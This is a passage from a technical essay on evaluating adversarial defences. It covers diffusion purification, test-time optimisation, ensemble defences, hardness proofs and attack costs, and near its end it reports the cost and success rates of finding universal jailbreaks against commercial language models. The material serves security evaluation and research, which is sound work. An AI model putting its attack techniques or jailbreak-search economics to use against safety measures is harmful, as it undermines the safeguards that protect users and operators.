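The number of draws needed depends on how noisy the gradient is. Suppose that, for one pixel, the average gradient is a tenth as large as its typical variation between draws, and that the variation follows a bell curve. A single draw gives the right sign 54% of the time. Averaging 20 draws raises this to 67%, 100 draws to 84% and 400 draws to 98%. PGD can work even when some signs are wrong. If all pixels behave like this one, a step based on 20 draws still has about a third of the effect of a step with every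 sign right.

This calculation doesn't depend on how many different choices the defence could make, which is why the random-resizing defence's 12,528 combinations didn't protect it. Attackers have mostly needed between 20 and 200 draws, a real but limited increase in computation. A defender who tries to make the answers steadier by voting over many random copies has to process every copy too.

### Purification by a diffusion model

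A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from pictures. DiffPure, the best-known defence that uses one, adds enough random noise to drown out the attacker's change, removes the noise in dozens of small steps, and passes the cleaned picture to an ordinary classifier. The defender runs a large network dozens of times for each answer, and the attacker does the same for every random draw of noise at every attack step.

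The attacker also needs a gradient through the whole chain. Standard software keeps every intermediate value in memory until it has computed the gradient, so memory use grows with the length of the chain. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) tried this on a related defence with 1,500 cleaning steps and ran out of GPU memory after 150. Evaluators long treated this memory limit as a reason to use approximate gradients.

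*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) presents a better approximation that also takes less computation. It calculates the gradient through a shortened chain, which removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. With 200 attack steps and 20 draws per step, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 46.84%, compared with 74.38% under the approximation its inventors had used. The accuracy of GDMP, a similar defence, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%. AutoAttack, the standard test, left DiffPure with 63.60%, so it overestimated DiffPure's robustness.

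Exact gradients also turned out to be practical to compute. The attacker stores only the picture after each cleaning step and the noise that step used. The program then works backwards through the steps. It recomputes each step from its stored picture, calculates that step's gradient, combines it with the gradient so far, and frees the memory. Du and colleagues report that GPU memory use stays constant and running time doubles. With exact gradients, *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.83% accuracy for DiffPure, and Du and colleagues measured 42.75%. The tests used different pictures and settings, but the shortened chain seems to have come within about four percentage points of the exact result.

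Exact gradients made the attack on the 1,500-step defence much stronger. This defence uses an energy-based model, a network that gives lower numbers to more natural pictures, and nudges each picture towards a lower number. On a version that Du and colleagues had retrained, an attack that treated the cleaning as doing nothing on the backward pass left 49.8% accuracy, and exact gradients left 6.08%. With 100 attack steps and 20 draws per step, the attack runs three million cleaning steps per picture. A full evaluation took 13 minutes per picture, or about 59 cents at the H100 price of $2.74 an hour. Re-checking a finished picture over many cleaned copies took 27 seconds, and a defender who wanted equally steady answers would need about that long for every picture.

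*Keep It Real* (2025) gives an even clearer example of an attack that used far more computation than necessary. It first attacked the defence through a network trained to imitate the purifier, which took about 2,000 GPU hours, mostly to create training data and train the imitator. It then calculated the gradient through the entire defence. That attack took two A100 GPUs two days, or 96 GPU hours, and left an estimated worst-case accuracy of 14.1% on 64 pictures that the classifier had got right before the attack.

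Bugs have also inflated the results. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reports faults in all the earlier programs for computing exact gradients through these defences. In some, rounding probably made the network run at slightly different points in the chain on the forward and backward passes. With these faults corrected, ten attack steps lowered DiffPure's accuracy under attack to 48.05%, while an earlier attack with more steps had left it at 62.11%. *DiffHammer* (Wang and colleagues, 2024) had introduced an attack designed for purifiers that works within 10 to 30 steps, but *DiffBreak* found that, with correct gradients, the attack's specialised features gave no significant advantage over a standard attack.

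The most extreme case in *DiffBreak* is MimicDiffusion, which builds a new picture from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. The original paper reported 92.67% accuracy, but its attack had no useful gradient to follow. Passing the gradient through the guidance requires second derivatives, which standard software leaves out unless the programmer asks for them. With these included, accuracy fell to 25.78% when the defence took a majority vote over 128 cleaned copies, and to 2.73% when a single wrong answer among the 128 counted as a success for the attack.

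Those two figures are far apart because evaluators disagree about what counts as a success against a random defence, which *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes as an open question. Suppose a defence mislabels an altered picture 10% of the time. An attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, but a majority vote over ten copies is almost never wrong. On DiffPure, Kassis and colleagues measured 17.19% accuracy when one error in ten tries counted as a successful attack and 39.45% under a majority vote. An evaluator should choose the rule that matches how the system works, considering the number of submissions for a spam filter that accepts unlimited retries and using a majority vote if the defender really takes one.

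Evaluators can also overstate an attack's success by recording the first random draw that the classifier gets wrong. Du and colleagues re-checked pictures from an earlier attack that had reportedly reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%, and they measured 61.57% accuracy over 50 cleaned copies of each picture.

Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that makes smooth changes across many neighbouring pixels. It left DiffPure and GDMP with at most 3.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10, even under a majority vote. The attack limits how different the picture looks instead of using an ℓ∞ budget, so it doesn't refute a claim about robustness at 8/255. Purifiers may still improve, and *TARO* (2026) presents one that holds up much better under this attack. But its developers tested it on only 64 pictures, in three trials, because each attack took so much computation. Slow defences get less testing, which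 makes good results on them harder to trust.

### Optimisation at test time

Other defences run their own optimisation on every picture before classifying it. This may adjust the picture or the network's internal values until some measure of consistency improves. Croce, Gowal and colleagues tested nine of these defences. The table compares each of the eight they tested at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 with the same network without the defence.

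| What the defence does to each picture | Time per answer | Reported accuracy | Measured accuracy | Network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves an equation meant to settle on a stable answer (SODEF) | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Takes one step towards a learned objective | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Raises confidence in the first answer | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Makes the picture look unaltered to a second network | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
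| Lowers confidence in every label at once | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Adds noise and cleans ten copies | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Restores structure that natural pictures share | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Makes the answers on two altered copies agree | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

Four of these defences made a robust network slightly worse. Only the defence that cleans ten copies added much, and its 33.7% was still well below what ordinary adversarial training achieved at the time. The table shows no sign that slower defences are more robust.

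The slowest defence runs 110 forward and backward passes to classify a picture. Croce, Gowal and colleagues attacked it with 1,000 steps, so each picture took at least 110,000 gradient evaluations. That would cost less than ten cents per picture, even on the much larger network used to estimate that 40,000 evaluations cost two cents. They also improved the attack by averaging the gradients at the intermediate pictures that the defence produces, instead of using only the final one.

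The inventors of the ninth defence, which corrects the values inside each layer, argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible, partly because the gradient of the optimisation was too hard to calculate. Croce, Gowal and colleagues calculated the gradient of only the final pass. At a budget of 2/255, 20 steps with this approximate gradient reduced accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5%, and a better version of PGD reduced it to 5.6%.

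A slow defence also means more computation for its owner, as it does for a language model that reasons for longer before answering. If a defence makes each pass 100 times slower, an attack of 2,000 passes still takes 2,000 times as much computation as one answer. But the defender has to do the extra computation for every picture, including unaltered ones. A service that labels a million pictures a day and faces 100 such attacks would run a million slow passes, while the attackers would run 200,000.

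### What RobustBench leaves out

*RobustBench*'s published rules exclude most of these defences from its leaderboard. Croce and colleagues rule out three kinds of classifier, each because standard attacks don't test it reliably:

- **Classifiers whose gradients are generally zero.** Gradient attacks have nothing to follow, and black-box attacks are usually weaker. An attack adapted to the particular defence may work, but it is hard to turn into a standard test.
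- **Classifiers that make random choices.** EoT often works but isn't always enough. The same picture may also get different labels on different runs, so robust accuracy no longer has the same meaning.
- **Classifiers that run an optimisation loop before answering.** Calculating a gradient through the loop is very difficult or extremely expensive.

Croce and colleagues argue that defences of these kinds often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. They restricted which defences their leaderboard accepts to keep it reliable, admitted that this could bias the leaderboard, and promised to lift the restrictions if reliable standard tests appeared.

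A defender can reply that a defence isn't weak just because it is hard to test. Croce and colleagues grant that randomness can improve robustness and help to produce certificates. Two years later, Croce, Gowal and colleagues wrote that the restrictions "may unnecessarily limit the development of robust models", and they called test-time defences promising despite their disappointing results. Some developers now make their defences easier to test. *NADD* (2026) describes a purifier with 38 cleaning steps, few enough for evaluators to compute the full gradient.

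The exclusions are reasonable for a leaderboard that has to run one test on every entry. Being excluded doesn't show whether a defence works. But the inventors of an excluded defence then have to show that they have attacked it properly, and they can't cite the large amount of computation this takes as evidence of robustness.

### The dispute over "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a randomised defence that did very well on the standard test. It makes four copies of a picture, at resolutions from 32 × 32 pixels down to 4 × 4, and adds noise, small shifts and colour changes. The network takes all four copies together as input. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that when an attack makes the final layer represent a dog as a car, the middle layers still mostly represent it as a dog. So they trained a small classifier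 on each layer and combined the predictions.

A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' scores in a way that stops one badly fooled layer from deciding the result. Suppose three layers give "dog" the scores 3, 4 and 1, and give "cat" 1, 2 and 20, because an attacker has fooled the third layer. The average is higher for "cat". CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score, which leaves 0, 0 and −19 for "dog" and −2, −2 and 0 for "cat". It then subtracts each label's highest score, which changes nothing here, and takes each label's median (or, within a single network, its third-highest score). The medians are 0 for "dog" and −2 for "cat", so "dog" wins.

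Fort and Lakshminarayanan's best combination without adversarial training kept about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, under the version of AutoAttack for randomised models. The best published figure on CIFAR-100 was 42.67%. The CIFAR-10 result came from 128 images, so it has a margin of error of about eight points either way. They also found that changes optimised against the model often looked like the target class, which they took as a sign of real robustness.

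Zhang and colleagues trained a model with the public code and plotted its loss over a two-dimensional slice of the possible changes to a picture. The surface had sharp spikes. Fixing the randomness made it smooth but left a dip where a search could get stuck. When they ran the planted-example test, the original attack found the example only 60% of the time. CrossMax caused much of the problem. It selects one layer's score for each label, so the gradient leaves out most of the other layers, and CrossMax can switch to a different layer as soon as the attacker changes the selected one's score.

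They therefore attacked a copy that averages the layers' scores, then tested the resulting adversarial examples on the full defence. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy left | Drop in points | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | | |
| PGD with 500 plain steps | 54.0% | 7.8 | Many plain steps |
| Transfer from the simplified copy | 32.6% | 21.4 | A new target for the attack |
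| EoT | 27.5% | 5.1 | Several draws per step |
| Up to 400 steps and 100 draws, different loss | 11.3% | 16.2 | More computation and a new loss |

The simplified copy accounts for 21.4 points (42%) of the total 50.5-point drop, and it needed hardly any extra computation. Longer runs and averaging account for another 12.9 points. The remaining 16.2 points came from more computation and a better loss together, and Zhang and colleagues don't separate the two. The split might have been different if they had added the pieces in another order.

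A second attack in the same report suggests that computation mattered less once the attacker had the right target. It used the simplified copy from the start, with 100 steps and 100 draws, and reduced accuracy to 16.4%. Letting the search exceed the budget at first, then bringing it back within the limit, lowered this to 15.3%. Using ten times as many steps lowered it only to 13.8%, a gain smaller than the variation between runs. Someone who had attacked the full defence directly and kept adding plain steps might have concluded that breaking it took an extremely large amount of computation.

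In the first version of their report, Zhang and colleagues wrongly claimed an accuracy near zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) traced the error. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured its limit of eight levels from the previous round's output instead of from the original picture. The changes reached about 16 levels after two rounds and 24 after three, and could reach 160/255 after twenty. Changes that large can erase a picture completely, so the result did not measure robustness at 8/255.

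Zhang and colleagues accepted the correction and published the figures in the table. They now save the altered pictures and use a separate program to evaluate them against the original pictures and the original defence. This check takes very little computation, and every evaluation of an attack that needs a lot of computation should include it.

Fort also objected that Zhang and colleagues had tested a small demonstration model. On a stronger version that combines all 54 layers, Fort's own attack within the proper budget left a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues' corrected attack left 13.8% on the weaker model, and they explain that the larger models and their training code weren't public. Both figures can be right because they describe different models. Even Fort's figure is less than half of the 48% originally claimed, although "over 20%" is inexact, and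 a stronger attack could lower it further.

Fort's other argument concerns what counts as an adversarial example. At a lecture in Lausanne, Fort showed the audience two pictures altered within 8/255. The model's answer had changed from "house" to "road" on one and from "sea" to "mountain" on the other, and most of the audience agreed with the new answers. If people see a road, the picture's true class has arguably changed, and the classifier hasn't made a mistake.

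This is a serious point about small, blurry pictures, but two examples are very little evidence. The audience also chose from a short list of labels, which may have steered them. To restore the demonstration model's score of 47.9% on CIFAR-100, people would have to agree with the classifier on about 34 of every 50 pictures that the attack turned from right to wrong. An evaluator could test whether they do by showing people a random sample of altered and unaltered pictures, with the full list of labels and without saying which pictures are altered.

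## Checking whether the difficulty can be proved

Even if a thorough evaluator finds no attack that needs less computation, someone else may find one next year. A proof that every possible attack needs a large amount of computation would rule this out. Researchers have proved several results about how hard it is to attack a classifier, but these results use "hard" in different senses, and most of them don't match a claim about how much computation an attack needs.

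### What a proof would have to show

A constant-factor slowdown multiplies the computation an attack needs by a fixed number, as when a defence makes each pass through the model 100 times slower. Such a slowdown can support a claim that attacks need more than a modest amount of computation if no attacker can avoid the slow part, but attackers have often avoided it by using approximate gradients or a simplified copy of the model.

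A problem is worst-case hard if no fast method solves every instance of it. Here an instance is a network, a picture and a perturbation budget. A method is fast (runs in polynomial time) if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the instance's size, such as its square or cube. A problem can be worst-case hard even if fast methods solve all but a few strange instances.

Average-case hardness means that every fast method fails on nearly all instances drawn from a stated distribution. A claim that attacking a classifier takes a very large amount of computation implies a limit on the attacker's chance of success on a new test picture, so it needs average-case hardness for that particular classifier and the pictures it will receive.

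A claim about how much computation an attack needs must also include numbers, and complexity theory describes only how running time grows. In that theory, an attack that takes n^20 steps on a picture of n numbers counts as fast, and one that takes 2^(n/1000) steps counts as slow. But on a CIFAR-10 picture, where n is 3,072, the first takes about 2^232 steps and the second takes about eight.

### Turning a logic puzzle into a classifier

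NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Deciding whether an attack on a classifier exists is in NP, because anyone given an altered picture can check it by measuring the change and running the classifier once. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP.

Marro and Lombardi prove that attacking ReLU classifiers is NP-hard, extending a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues. They show how to turn any puzzle of a standard kind, called 3SAT, into a classifier. A 3SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as these:

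(a or b or c), (not a or not b or c), (a or not b or not c)

The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. The matching classifier works as follows:

1. The picture has one number between 0 and 1 for each variable. A number above ½ means true, and any other number means false.
2. In the original picture every number is exactly ½. The budget ε is also ½, so the attacker may choose any values from 0 to 1.
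3. The classifier answers 0 on the original picture. On any other picture it answers 1 if the choices make every clause true, and 0 if they don't.

For the three clauses above, the picture (0.9, 0.2, 0.3) makes a true and the other two variables false. Every clause is then true, so the label changes from 0 to 1. An adversarial example exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. (Marro and Lombardi count any change of label as a success for the attacker.)

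ReLU units are enough to build this classifier. "Not a" is 1 − a. If μ is the smallest gap between two values that z can take, then (ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − μ))/μ is a switch that gives 1 when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Applying the switch to a + b gives "a or b", and applying it to a + b − 1 gives "a and b".

Three variables allow eight choices, and anyone can try them all. With 300 variables there are 2^300, and nobody has published a method that is fast on every such puzzle. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question, which asks if every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. *AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International, 2026) reported that the question was still open in late November 2026. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026), published the same day, reported rumours of AI discoveries too dangerous to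 publish.

### Why this protects no particular network

The NP-hardness theorem applies to undefended networks as well as defended ones, and attackers fool undefended networks in a few gradient steps. NP-hardness is therefore not evidence that a defended network is harder to attack than an undefended one.

The hard instances are networks built to encode logic puzzles. Marro and Lombardi write that they chose these networks without considering how likely they are to arise naturally. Complete verifiers, which search exhaustively, can determine in seconds whether some trained networks with thousands of units are robust. NP-hardness is also a problem for the defender, because unless P equals NP, no fast method can prove every robust network robust.

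Approximate search is also hard in the worst case. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that approximating a ReLU network's highest output to within any fixed factor is NP-hard. But networks with random weights are easy to attack, as Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) prove in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. They study inputs of d numbers with Euclidean length √d. With high probability, the network's output and the length of its gradient are both around 1, and the gradient hardly changes at distances well below √d. The network is therefore almost linear near the input, and one gradient step of roughly constant length changes the sign of the output. For d = 3,072, √d is about 55, so the step changes the input by around 2% of its length,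 up to a constant factor. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to units other than ReLU.

Random networks also differ from trained ones, and Bubeck and colleagues note that adversarial training can make a network fairly robust to one-step attacks. So trained networks could fall anywhere between the random networks and the disguised puzzles in how hard they are to attack.

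Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that puzzle networks can stay hard even after a little random noise destroys any exact coincidences among their weights. The proof starts from 3SAT puzzles in which either some choice of values makes every clause true or every choice leaves at least a tenth of them false. It turns each puzzle into a network with four ReLU units per clause, so the network's highest output differs between the two cases by an amount that grows with the number of clauses. Random noise of about 0.0005 on every weight then leaves the answer unchanged with a probability above 99.96%. A method that was fast on all such noisy networks would therefore solve NP problems quickly, with the help of random choices. But each network still starts as a puzzle, and Soltanalian doesn't claim that typical trained networks are hard.

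### Why training a robust network is harder still

An attacker wants to know whether any permitted change alters the label. A developer has to rule out every such change just to check one set of weights, and wants to know whether any set of weights passes that check.

Marro and Lombardi prove that the developer's problem of training a robust network is complete for the class Σ₂ᴾ, even when the network has to be robust on only one picture. Complexity theorists conjecture that the hardest problems in this class would stay hard even with a machine that instantly solved every NP problem. If so, robust training is, in the worst case, strictly harder than attacking. Marro and Lombardi suggest that this helps explain why attackers keep breaking new defences.

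The explanation is only partly convincing. A network that gives every picture the same label is perfectly robust under the theorem's definition, so the hard cases depend on a rule about which weights the developer may use. The theorem is also about finding weights that work on a given picture, while in practice developers have trouble with new pictures. Tramèr noted that adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training pictures, but it fails on new ones.

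*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2019) gives a better argument for the same idea. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues construct two tasks on which a robust classifier exists and a few examples contain enough information to find it, but no efficient learning method can find it. For one task, this result covers methods that learn only from statistics of the data, and for the other it depends on a cryptographic assumption. A simple method still learns to label unaltered inputs correctly. Difficulty in finding a robust classifier helps the attacker, so it can't support a claim that attacks need very large amounts of computation.

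### How Counter-Attack reverses the asymmetry

Marro and Lombardi's defence, Counter-Attack, refuses any picture it can successfully attack within ε. If its own attack is exact, it is secure against changes of up to ε. An attacker who can make changes larger than ε has to find a wrongly labelled picture that has no differently labelled picture within ε of it. This problem has the same nested form as the developer's problem in robust training. Running the defence is only NP-hard, whereas Marro and Lombardi prove that the attacker's problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete.

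For example, suppose a picture has one pixel, the classifier labels it "cat" for values up to 99 and "truck" from 100, and ε is eight levels. Counter-Attack refuses every value from 92 to 107, because a change of at most eight levels would alter the label. To get a cat picture with value 91 accepted as a truck, the attacker has to raise the value to 108, a change of 17 levels. This target is obvious with one pixel, but with thousands the attacker may have to test many candidates, each of which takes a full run of the defence.

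This result still doesn't show how much computation an attack needs in practice, because it concerns the worst case. Marro and Lombardi expect Counter-Attack to be easy to fool in practice if the attacker's budget is much larger than ε. The defender also has to solve an NP-hard problem for every picture, including unaltered ones. Marro and Lombardi prove that attacking any polynomial-time classifier is a problem in NP, so a fast classifier can't give the defender a bigger advantage.

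### A classifier protected by signatures

*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2020) constructs a classifier for which small adversarial changes exist for many test inputs, but finding one means breaking a cryptographic assumption. Claims that attacking a classifier requires very large amounts of computation depend on this property.

The construction combines digital signatures, which HAWK was meant to provide, with an ordinary classifier that makes few mistakes on unaltered inputs but many when an attacker may change a small number of positions. The signer has a secret signing key, and anyone with the matching verification key can check whether a signature belongs to a given message. If the signature scheme is secure, a polynomial-time attacker without the signing key has a negligible chance of producing a valid signature for a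 new message.

In the simplest version, every input comes with a signature of that input. The new classifier checks the signature, gives the old classifier's answer if the signature is valid, and otherwise refuses to answer. But the developer needs to get the verification key from somewhere, and only someone with the secret key can produce more examples.

Garg and colleagues solve both problems by generating a fresh pair of keys for each input and attaching the verification key as well. On its own, this would let an attacker swap in a different verification key and sign anything, so they store the verification key in an error-correcting code. The code adds enough redundancy that a decoder recovers the original key unless the attacker changes a sizeable fraction of the positions, which would exceed their budget.

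The complete input consists of x, its signature and the encoded verification key. A polynomial-time attacker can try three things:

- Changing only the signature gains nothing, because the classifier either refuses or gives the same label as before.
- Changing x and keeping the key requires a valid signature for the new x, which the attacker would have to forge.
- Replacing the key takes more changes than the budget allows.

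The attacker's success rate therefore exceeds the old classifier's ordinary error rate by at most a negligible amount. Full access to the model doesn't help, because the model doesn't contain the signing key. The attacker can ignore the signature check while searching for a change to x that fools the old classifier, but the altered input still has to pass the check.

An attacker with unlimited computation finds such a change to x and then tries every possible signature until one is valid. The signature is short, so replacing it uses little of the budget. This attack succeeds at least as often as an unlimited attack on the old classifier.

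A classifier can't always refuse to answer, for instance when a car has to react to a traffic sign. Garg and colleagues give a second construction in which the classifier always answers, for a specially designed task with two labels. The construction repeats the signature so many times that the attacker can't change every copy. The classifier has a negligible error rate against polynomial-time attackers and an error rate of at least 50% against attackers with unlimited computation.

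### Why signatures don't protect ordinary pictures

The signature proves that nobody has changed the input since an honest party signed it, but the old classifier is as fragile as before. Ordinary pictures arrive without a signature, and the person who submits a picture is often the attacker, such as a spammer who made the picture and could sign it too.

A manufacturer could build cameras that sign their photographs, but harmless resizing or compression would invalidate the signature. If someone put a misleading sticker on a truck before the picture was taken, the camera would still give the photograph a valid signature. The proof is also stated in terms of how many positions the attacker changes. The usual tests use an ℓ∞ budget, which allows a small change to every number, so the proof would need reworking to cover them.

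Garg and colleagues leave open whether image classifiers can get similar protection. They also mention a discouraging 2019 result by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody. If the positions in an input are statistically independent and the budget counts how many are changed, polynomial-time attackers can find adversarial examples by changing only a small share of them. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, so this doesn't settle the question for images.

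Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. If a computer can efficiently generate a task's inputs, and attackers with unlimited computation succeed noticeably more often than polynomial-time attackers, then some problems in NP are hard on average, which implies that P and NP are different. Proving such a gap for an image classifier without any assumptions would therefore also prove that P and NP are different. For now, a defender can at best hope for a proof that rests on an unproven assumption, as the security of ciphers does. HAWK's designers also relied on such an assumption, and it gave less security than they thought.

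### An attack or a defence for every task

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, prove a result about all classification tasks with two labels, provided that a modest amount of computation is enough to learn them. They measure computation by the number of logic gates in a circuit. If the stronger side has about S gates and its opponents have fewer than about √S, at least one of these exists:

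- a single attack that fools every such defender, or
- a single defence that withstands every such attacker.

The square root comes from the proof, which treats the contest as a game. The game can be written as a table with a row for every small attacker and a column for every small defender. Each entry measures how often the defender labels the attacker's inputs correctly and how well it can tell them from natural inputs. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each side has a best random mixture of strategies, and the value of the game determines which side's mixture is good enough to win. A mixture of roughly √S circuits comes close to the best one, and each circuit has roughly √S gates, so the whole mixture has about S gates.

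If the defenders win, the developer publishes an ordinary trained classifier together with a rule for flagging suspicious inputs. A secret coin toss determines whether the rule flags inputs that the winning mixture marks as suspicious or inputs that the mixture and the published classifier label differently. The second check is useful because two different labels can't both be right. In tasks with many valid answers, such as writing text, a disagreement doesn't show that either answer is wrong, so the proof doesn't carry over.

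The theorem doesn't show which alternative holds for a task like CIFAR-10. Gluch and colleagues do construct a task on which the attacker wins. It uses cryptography to protect the attack, unlike the signature construction, which uses it to protect the classifier. Each input contains a public encryption key, a visible bit and an encrypted bit, and the encrypted bit is the true label. In natural inputs the two bits agree, so a classifier can copy the visible one. The attacker chooses the visible bit at random, so the copied label is wrong half the time, and a defender can't detect this without breaking the encryption.

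When a defence does exist, its guarantee is of little use against an attacker with comparable resources. If we ignore constants and count each arithmetic operation as one gate, a developer who uses 10^24 operations gets a guarantee only against attackers who use fewer than about 10^12. A GPU running at 10^15 operations per second performs 10^12 operations in a millisecond. To extend the guarantee to an attacker who makes a million gradient evaluations at 69 billion operations each, the developer would need about 5 × 10^33 operations, which would take the same GPU 150 billion years. An attacker who exceeds the limit may still fail, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

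The guarantee also does not depend on ε. The attacker may submit any input, however different from a natural one. The defence counts as successful if the classifier labels most of the attacker's inputs correctly or if the rule flags them at a different rate from natural inputs. A classifier could mislabel every picture that an attacker alters within 8/255 and still meet this definition, as long as the flagging rates differed.

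The required difference in flagging rates can be tiny. In one example from Gluch and colleagues, the classifier must have an error rate below 25% on the attacker's inputs, or the rates must differ by at least 0.005 percentage points. If the rule flags about half of all inputs, a defender would need more than a hundred million inputs to notice a difference that small.

### The scale of cryptographic difficulty

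A day of computation on a large cluster is tiny by the standards of cryptography. A thousand GPUs that each perform 10^15 operations per second complete about 8.6 × 10^22 operations in a day, or about 2^76. Even if each trial took only one operation, the cluster would need about 11 trillion years to try all 2^128 values of a 128-bit key. Nasr and colleagues can therefore accept cryptographic difficulty as real security and still reject a defence that a cluster breaks in 24 hours.

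The table uses the earlier estimate of 69 billion operations per gradient evaluation and, for the month-long search, a GPU that achieves 10^14 operations per second.

| Computation | Operations |
|---|---|
| 40,000 gradient evaluations on one picture | 2^51 |
| One million gradient evaluations | 2^56 |
| A month on one GPU | 2^68 |
| A day on 1,000 GPUs at 10^15 operations per second | 2^76 |
| Trying every 128-bit key, at one operation per trial | 2^128 |

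Making every pass 100 times slower multiplies the attack's computation by less than 2^7. For the attack with 40,000 gradient evaluations to need as much computation as a key search, a defender would have to make each pass 2^77 times slower, which would slow the classification of a single picture by the same factor. Ciphers avoid this problem because one extra bit in the key doubles the attacker's search and adds almost nothing to the work of encrypting a message.

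## Comparing the cost with what real attackers can spend

No practical image classifier has a security margin close to a cipher's, so a defender who relies on attacks being expensive has to consider who could afford them. That depends on access to the model as well as money. Two people with the same budget can face very different costs if one has a copy of the model and the other has only an account on the website that runs it.

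### A copy of the model, an account, or two seconds

Zhang and colleagues' attack on the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence used up to 40,000 gradient evaluations per picture, which cost roughly 2.1 cents and take roughly 28 seconds on a rented H100. Those figures apply to an offline attacker, who has the model's weights and searches on private hardware. Some services ban accounts that seem to be trying out attacks, but an attacker with a copy of the model can test everything on the copy and submit only the input that worked, as Goodfellow (2018) points out in *New CleverHans Feature*.

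An online attacker has only black-box access. Each full gradient on a CIFAR-10 picture would take 6,144 queries, and copying the attack exactly would take about 246 million. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports that X, formerly Twitter, allows 2,400 posts a day. At that rate, one account would need 280 years for one picture. Nobody would attack this way, because black-box methods such as Square Attack need only thousands of queries, though they are usually weaker.

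The online attacker could also search offline on a substitute model and submit the result to the target. The search then sends the target no suspicious queries, but Debenedetti and colleagues note that the attack succeeds less often because the change isn't tailored to the target. Training a better substitute on the target's answers would use up queries again.

Goodfellow also describes an attacker who has a perfect copy of the model but doesn't know the input in advance and has little time. Someone tampering with a live video feed would face these limits. The attack's 400 steps must run in sequence, but the 100 random draws within each step can run in parallel. With two seconds per picture, the attacker would need about 15 GPUs. With a thirtieth of a second, the usual time between video frames, even 100 GPUs would finish only 48 of the 400 steps. If the camera always films the same gate,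 though, the attacker can prepare a change in advance, so the attack is effectively offline.

### Spreading the cost over many uses

The cost of an attack per use has three parts:

cost per use = D/N + G + U

D is the cost of discovering the attack, N is the number of inputs the attacker uses it on, G is the cost of any search each new input needs, and U is the cost of submitting each input.

Suppose an attack costs $50,000 to find and then works on a million inputs without further searching. Each use costs five cents, plus the cost of submitting the input. If the defender notices the attack and repairs the classifier after 1,000 uses, each use has cost $50 plus submission. If each input instead needs its own $50,000 search, attacking all million would cost $50 billion.

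Most attacks on defended image classifiers fall in between, because the attacker can reuse the program but has to run a new search for each picture. If a week of a researcher's time costs $4,000 and each search costs 2.1 cents, the attacker pays about $4.02 per picture for a thousand pictures and 2.5 cents for a million, and never less than 2.1 cents. A spammer may not need a million searches, since they can send one altered advertisement repeatedly until the service starts blocking copies of it. Some changes also work on many pictures. In 2016 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found single patterns that fool ordinary, undefended classifiers on most of the pictures an attacker adds them to.

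The clearest recent prices for a reusable attack come from jailbreaks of language models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, call a jailbreak universal if it works on more than 75% of test requests in at least one of five areas, such as cyberattacks or explosives. In July 2026 they tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks on each of four leading models. Finding a universal one cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who used the $58 jailbreak for 100 requests would pay about 58 cents per request, plus the usual price of the answers.

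These prices assume that the attacker already has the team's toolkit and picks combinations from it at random. When experts chose the combinations, 385 of 500 attempts on Grok 4.5 produced a universal jailbreak, compared with 63 of 1,000 random attempts. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, experts succeeded in 231 of 500 attempts and random selection in 18 of 1,000. On average, an expert needs one or two attempts on either model, while a random search needs about 16 on Grok and 56 on Gemini, although the expert's time also costs money.

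Neither search found a universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For those two models, Timm and colleagues give only a minimum cost, and it applies only to their kind of search because they left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. They also point out that an attacker stopped by one model can try another. If several models would serve the attacker equally well, the relevant cost is that of breaking the weakest one.

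### Why some queries cost more than others

An online attacker's queries don't all cost the same. Suppose someone wants to get a forbidden picture past a social network's filter. Uploading a harmless picture costs almost nothing, but each upload that the filter flags brings the account closer to a ban. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore calculate the cost as

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

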